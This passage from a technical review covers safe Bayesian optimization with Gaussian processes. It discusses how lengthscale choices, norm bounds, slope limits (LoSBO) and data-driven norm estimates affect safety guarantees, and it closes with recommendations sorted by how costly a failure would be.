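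Their algorithm, HE-CV-UCB, keeps a finite set of models, at least one of which must be adequate for the guarantee to hold. It picks the design with the lowest plausible CVaR under any surviving model, which it treats as the optimistic model, and then finds the model that is most pessimistic about that design. It tests the design under the conditions where the pessimistic model's upper bound exceeds the optimistic model's lower bound by the most. The algorithm drops either model if its accumulated errors exceed what noise and its own intervals allow. At the end, it recommends the tested design with the lowest worst-case CVaR across the surviving models.

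In a test where the environment's true lengthscale was 0.2, the algorithm dropped two models with lengthscales of 2 and 8 after medians of 4 and 13 trials. It kept the correct model in all five runs. Elimination was much faster than in Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani's tests, probably because these lengthscales were 10 and 40 times the true value and because the algorithm tests pessimistic models as well as optimistic ones. Testing pessimistic models weakens the regret bound, which grows in proportion to the number of models, whereas bounds for one-sided elimination grow with its square root.

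Margraf and colleagues also built a function in which a narrow spike in the environmental conditions determines the best design. HE-CV-UCB came close to zero regret over ten runs. The methods that chose or averaged models by likelihood kept favouring long lengthscales, which fit most of the data well but miss the spike. HE-CV-UCB's trials concentrated near the spike because the models already agreed everywhere else, and those trials showed which lengthscales were wrong.

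On three applied problems, the candidate models came from related tasks, with no guarantee that any was adequate. HE-CV-UCB had the lowest final regret when tuning a chemical reactor and a logic solver with 26 settings. On a robot pushing task, it only matched the best rival using the same candidates, and a model fitted from scratch did better. All the experiments fixed β at 3 instead of using the value from the theorem.

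The reactor's loss included a large penalty for exceeding a safe temperature. The candidate models came from smaller reactors, which are easier to cool, so the models underestimate the danger. HE-CV-UCB may deliberately test conditions in which the reactor overheats. That is acceptable in a simulator, but it would violate a constraint that has to hold in every trial.

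## Adapting the lengthscale when no unsafe trial is allowed

A-GP-UCB and LB-GP-UCB can start with a lengthscale ℓ that is far too long because they are allowed to try any input and learn from bad results. Under a safety constraint, a bad result can be a crash. Fiedler and colleagues reject Berkenkamp and colleagues' schedule for shrinking ℓ as a way to correct a wrong lengthscale in safe exploration, because the algorithm might try unsafe inputs.

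### Low regret does not mean few crashes

The regret theorem for the schedule allows a regret of up to 2B for every trial before ℓ is short enough. The earlier example function is safe to the left of x ≈ 1.20. On the interval from −3 to 3, A-GP-UCB would start with ℓ₀ = 6, the width of the interval, and with g(t) = ln t it would need 403 trials to bring ℓ down to 1. With B = 1.24, the function's norm, those trials would add at most about 1,000 to the total regret, or 0.001 per trial over a million trials, so the guarantee would hold even if all 403 were crashes.

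A no-regret algorithm can crash infinitely often. If it crashes on trials 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the share of trials that end in a crash still tends to zero.

Safety also does not imply low regret. A learner that repeats its safe starting input forever never crashes, but its regret grows linearly unless that input is the best one. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, point out that expanding the safe region can also cause high regret. In the example, a trial near the edge at 1.20 has a value near 0 and a regret of about 1.

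Starting with a long lengthscale and shrinking it also means that the dangerous errors come first, because the learner extrapolates furthest when it has the least data. Suppose a safe learner combined the GP-only rule with A-GP-UCB's starting values, B₀ = 1 and ℓ₀ = 6. Without noise, β is 1, and the learner would certify every point within 0.83ℓ₀ of x = 0 as safe after a single measurement of 1 there. That covers the whole interval, 30 percent of which is unsafe for the example function.

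The user cannot simply wait for this phase to pass, because its length depends on the unknown correct lengthscale. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, note that the schedule guarantees neither safety nor when the model's function space will contain the true function. Since a fixed schedule does not use the measurements, the user could instead shorten ℓ before the first trial, but would need to know how short to make it.

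Fiedler and colleagues stress that a hard safety requirement rules out a tuning phase. Trying several settings until the violations stop would already break the requirement.

### Old certificates survive a shorter lengthscale

Shortening ℓ during a SafeOpt run, perhaps because a measurement was lower than predicted, does not undo earlier mistakes. The algorithm adds newly certified inputs to the safe set and never removes any. Its lower bounds also never fall, because it intersects each new confidence interval with the old ones.

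In the example, the learner measures 1 at x = 0 and uses ℓ = 4 and β = 2. At x = 1.5 the interval runs from 0.21 to 1.66, so the learner certifies this input even though its true value is −0.30. The learner then switches to ℓ = 1, which gives an interval from −1.57 to 2.22. The intersection of the two intervals is still 0.21 to 1.66, so x = 1.5 remains certified.

To withdraw the mistake, the learner has to rebuild almost everything except the measurements:

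1. Recompute μ and σ at every input from all the data, using the new ℓ.
2. Recompute β, with a larger norm bound B if the shorter lengthscale requires one.
3. Discard every interval computed under the old ℓ. The learner can replay the run under the new ℓ and intersect the intervals it would have had after each trial.
4. Rebuild the safe set from the original seed set S₀, not from the latest safe set.
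5. Recompute the expanders and maximizers.

In the example, the certified radius falls from 1.89 to 0.47. The smaller radius excludes some safe inputs, but the learner has no valid evidence yet that they are safe.

The confidence theorem assumes a kernel fixed in advance, so it does not directly cover bounds rebuilt with a lengthscale changed in response to the data. If the user lists ten possible lengthscales before the run and gives each a tenth of the permitted failure probability δ, the theorem covers a switch to any of them for which the norm bound is valid.

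Some algorithms avoid the problem by not keeping old certificates. The GP-only rule on the quadrotor used the current model's bounds, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) also recomputes the safe set from the current lower bounds at each iteration. Recomputing the set cannot undo an unsafe trial. The paper's safety theorem also applies per iteration, which is weaker than a guarantee for the whole run. If each trial has a 1 percent risk, the risk over 20 trials could be as high as 20 percent.

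### Starting short and lengthening

The opposite plan starts with a short ℓ and lengthens it once the data look smooth. This avoids the dangerous first phase but fails later for a more basic reason.

Suppose the learner has measured the example function without noise at six inputs, x = 0, 0.1, ..., 0.5, and is considering x = 0.6, where the true value is 0.64. A second function could have the same six values but drop to −0.30 at x = 0.6. The learner would see identical data from both functions, so it must make the same decision for both. If it tries x = 0.6, the trial is safe for the first function and unsafe for the second.

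Fitting ℓ to the data does not help, because both functions produce the same six measurements. These are more than ten trillion times as probable under ℓ = 1 as under ℓ = 0.05, whichever function produced them.

The argument also works with noise. Until the learner first tries an input where the two functions differ, its measurements have the same distribution under both. If the functions differ only at x = 0.6, the learner therefore tries that input with the same probability p on both. A learner whose failure probability is at most δ on both functions must have p ≤ δ, so it almost never leaves the explored region.

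Only an assumption made before the run can rule out the second function. Under ℓ = 1, its norm is at least about 37,000, so a user who knows that B = 2 is valid at ℓ = 1 can safely try x = 0.6. Under ℓ = 0.05, the first function has norm 4.05 and the second can have a norm as low as 2.01, so any B that admits the first also admits the second. A learner that switches from ℓ = 0.05 to ℓ = 1 has therefore added an assumption that the data cannot support.

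*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about learning to control an unknown system, that nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions. Measurements also can never prove that the norm bound B is large enough, because finite data generally give only a lower bound on a function's norm, as Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026).

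### Using a known lower limit throughout

Suppose the user knows that f has norm at most B under some lengthscale between ℓ_min and ℓ_max. By Bull's lemma, its norm under ℓ_min is at most (ℓ_max/ℓ_min)^(d/2)·B, where d is the input dimension. The learner can use ℓ_min with this larger bound for every trial. The kernel never changes, so the ordinary confidence theorem applies.

Wang and de Freitas's optimizer could approach its lower limit gradually, but a safe learner has to start there.

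This is valid but can be extremely slow. With four inputs, B = 2 and lengthscales between 0.1 and 1, the scaled bound is 200, so one noise-free measurement of 1 certifies safety only within a radius of 0.0005.

A less conservative rule follows from the same theorem. The user lists several lengthscales and assumes that f has norm at most B under at least one of them. The learner certifies an input only if it passes the safety test under every listed lengthscale with that B. At least one of the models has valid bounds, so the certified inputs are safe with probability at least 1 − δ, even if nobody knows which model it is. In the four-input example, the first radius is now 0.047, more than 90 times as large as before. If the correct lengthscale might lie between two on the list, Bull's lemma shows that a small increase in B is enough to account for it.

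Under this assumption, the learner can sometimes justify lengthening ℓ. It may drop a listed lengthscale when the smallest norm consistent with the data exceeds B. For the six measurements above and ℓ = 0.05, that norm is 1.98. A seventh measurement at x = −0.1 raises it to 2.17, so with B = 2 the learner can drop ℓ = 0.05. It can do this only because the user has committed to the same B for every lengthscale. That commitment also excludes the function with the hidden drop.

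### LoSBO takes the lengthscale out of the safety rule

LoSBO, the variant by Fiedler and colleagues that expands only from measured values, needs neither ℓ nor B for safety. Its rule, given earlier, certifies x′ if y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where y is the value measured at x, L is the slope limit and E is the noise limit. The proof takes one line. Since y = f(x) + ε and the noise ε is at most E,

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) = y − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

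If L and E are correct and the seed set is safe, every trial is certain to be safe, not just safe with high probability. LoSBO also keeps its old certificates, which is harmless here because each one depends on a single measurement and on L and E, and none of these change when ℓ does.

The algorithm still uses the GP to choose which safe input to try next. The user can refit or adjust ℓ and change β after every trial, and at worst the search will be slow or incomplete. The user can also return to the schedules from ordinary optimization if the algorithm picks only from LoSBO's safe set, but their regret guarantees do not carry over.

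For the example function, L = 1.12 is correct. Without noise, the measurement at x = 0 certifies inputs up to x = 0.89. A second measurement at x = 0.89 gives 0.34 and extends the certified region to x = 1.19, just short of the true edge at x = 1.20.

Noise makes the steps shorter, because a measurement less than E above the threshold h certifies no new inputs as safe. Fiedler and colleagues recommend considering an E of twice the true noise limit. This keeps the certified values far enough above the threshold that noise can't push a safe input's reading below it and trigger a costly emergency stop.

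Normally distributed noise has no strict limit, so with it the guarantee is only probabilistic. If E is three standard deviations, a reading is too high by more than E in 0.13 percent of trials, and this happens at least once in about 2.7 percent of 20-trial runs.

LoSBO has no proof of full exploration, because SafeOpt's proof relies on using the GP's bounds to expand the safe set, and LoSBO does not use them for this. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, but they did not see this in their experiments. They also saw no safety violations.

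The original LoSBO needs a grid, which becomes impractical with many input dimensions. Its safe set is a union of balls around the tested inputs (plus the seed set), each with radius (y − E − h)/L. A second version, LoS-GP-UCB, searches each ball for the input with the highest upper confidence bound, so it needs no grid and has the same safety guarantee.

### An understated slope limit fails in the same way

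LoSBO's safety depends on the assumed L rather than on ℓ and B. In the example, if L is set to 0.5 instead of 1.12, LoSBO uses the first measurement to certify inputs up to x = 2, where the true value is −0.59. This is nearly the same mistake as using ℓ = 4 with β = 2.

A smaller underestimate, of 20 percent, is also enough to cause a violation. With L = 0.9, the first measurement certifies inputs up to 1.11, which are all safe. A second measurement at 1.11 extends the certified region to 1.22, slightly past the true edge.

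The learner cannot safely estimate the slope limit L during exploration, either. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating L requires trials, which must themselves be safe. The steepest slope among safe inputs is only a lower bound on L, because the function can drop more steeply just outside them. If the function jumps, as the quadrotor's score nearly did, no useful L exists.

L has the advantage that an engineer can interpret it as a limit on how much the performance can change when a setting changes by one unit. Fiedler and colleagues (2025) suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, and they say practitioners must judge the assumption case by case. Overstating L only slows exploration, since the steps shrink in proportion. A margin is therefore easier to choose for L than for ℓ, because too short an ℓ can also invalidate the norm bound.

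### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the GP in the safety rule but replace the guessed B with an estimate. They fix the kernel and its lengthscale, usually a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and ℓ = 0.1 on inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1. The algorithm then estimates the norm before each trial:

1. A neural network makes a first guess from the norm of the GP's mean and from how densely the trials cover the domain.
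2. The algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise. Each is a sum of kernel bumps, some centred at tested inputs and the rest placed at random, so its norm is easy to compute.
3. It sorts the norms and discards some of the largest, nearly 80 with the published settings.
4. It uses the largest remaining norm or the network's guess, whichever is higher.

The estimate Bₜ replaces B in the multiplier β. It also replaces B in the earlier bound on the difference between two function values, and the resulting bound, Bₜ·√(2 − 2k(x, x′)), replaces the slope limit.

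Instead of a known B, the guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the true function is fixed and that nobody can sample from the process that produced it. They describe their approach as essentially Bayesian. A user no longer has to specify a norm bound, but still has to choose how many random bumps to use and how large their weights may be.

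Those choices have a large effect. In one dimension, the published settings use 500 bumps with weights between −1 and 1. Before any measurements, the root-mean-square norm of such a sum is √(500/3), or about 13. This value does not depend on ℓ, because each bump has norm 1 under its own kernel. If ℓ is four times too long, a function's norm under this Matérn kernel can be up to eight times as large, but the initial estimate stays the same.

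When the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees with 99 percent confidence that a run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89. That allows a violation in about one run in nine, far more than a hard safety requirement usually permits.

#### Two problems with the running estimate

In the proof, the algorithm uses the smaller of the new and previous norm estimates, so the estimate Bₜ can only fall. (The pseudocode reverses the inequality, which would keep the estimate at its starting value of infinity.) Falling estimates make exploration faster, but they can hide a lengthscale that is too long, because the algorithm discards a higher estimate even when a surprisingly low measurement shows that the norm must be higher.

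The guarantee for a whole run also has a gap, because the proof does not account for how the chances of error can add up over the trials. The smallest of several estimates is too low if any one of them is. Dividing both error allowances among the trials would fix this. For 30 trials, the algorithm would then need at least 3,100 random functions instead of 1,000.

#### What the tests show

Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 random functions with norms between 1 and 10. It was too low for two of them, well within the permitted failure rate. However, the typical starting norm of 13 was already above every norm in the test. The measurements also came from the whole domain, including unsafe parts that a safe learner could not sample.

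In a one-dimensional example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with B = 1 and failed to find the optimum in time with B = 25. The new algorithm found the optimum without any unsafe trials. It also improved the controllers in six simulated tasks with up to eight inputs and tuned two controller settings on a real inverted pendulum in 30 iterations, all without a safety violation.

For these experiments, the algorithm also estimated separate norms on small cubes around the tested inputs. A function that is smooth in its safe region can change sharply outside it, for example when a controller becomes unstable. A global norm bound then slows exploration everywhere, while a local bound allows longer steps in smooth regions.

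Tokmak and colleagues repeated the one-dimensional example with kernels that differed from the one used to create the function. The algorithm still explored safely, but they offer no guarantee for this case. A test on one function is weak evidence, particularly since Fiedler and colleagues found that risk varied greatly between functions.

The estimator that Wenzel and colleagues proposed in 2026 has a firmer mathematical basis. It fits the smoothest function in the RKHS through increasingly dense sets of points and extrapolates how its norm levels off. If the true function lies outside the RKHS, the norm keeps growing, which would reveal the problem. But the method requires noise-free measurements at points already safe to try, and a function somewhat smoother than the RKHS demands. It also excludes the squared-exponential kernel, for which the necessary theory does not yet exist. A user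 could therefore apply it in a simulator to help choose B, but it cannot determine how the function behaves outside the safe region of a real machine.

### Choosing a method by the cost of failure

**If a single failure could injure someone or destroy the system**, the choice of method depends first on whether reliable limits on the slope and noise are available. With both, LoSBO is the method to use, and ℓ can be tuned freely. Without a slope limit, the GP's bounds should be used only if there is independent evidence for a lower limit on ℓ and for B. In that case, ℓ should stay at its shortest plausible value throughout, or an input should be tried only if the bounds show it to be safe under every plausible lengthscale. If neither kind of evidence exists, trials on the real system should stay within the inputs already known to be safe, and the search should continue in a simulator. An automatic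 fit should never lengthen ℓ for a safety constraint.

**If the system can survive a few failures**, as when a robot can fall without damage, the user can allow a limited number of them. Fiedler and colleagues recommend crash-aware optimization here, because accepting a few crashes allows bolder exploration and better final settings. Tokmak and colleagues' estimate is also reasonable, as is Zhang and colleagues' method, which widens its margin when it counts too many unsafe trials. Fixed values such as β = 2 are suitable here too. Stenger and colleagues note that such heuristics often invalidate the guarantees but can still produce usefully cautious behaviour.

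With a failure budget, it makes sense to lengthen ℓ in small steps and test each new value close to known inputs. In the example with ℓ = 4, the model's lower bound at x = 0.7 is 0.64, but a trial there would give 0.54. That trial is safe and, if the noise is small, proves the model wrong. SafeOpt would instead favour the far edge at x = 1.89, where the value is −0.55. Whenever a result falls below the model's lower bound, the learner should shorten ℓ and rebuild the safe set from S₀.

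**If bad trials waste only time or money**, the user doesn't need a safe set. They can start with a long ℓ and use A-GP-UCB or LB-GP-UCB, or an ordinary fit if the function probably varies at a similar rate everywhere. The same applies to experiments on a simulator of a dangerous system, as long as the resulting settings go through one of the stricter procedures before anyone tries them on the real system.
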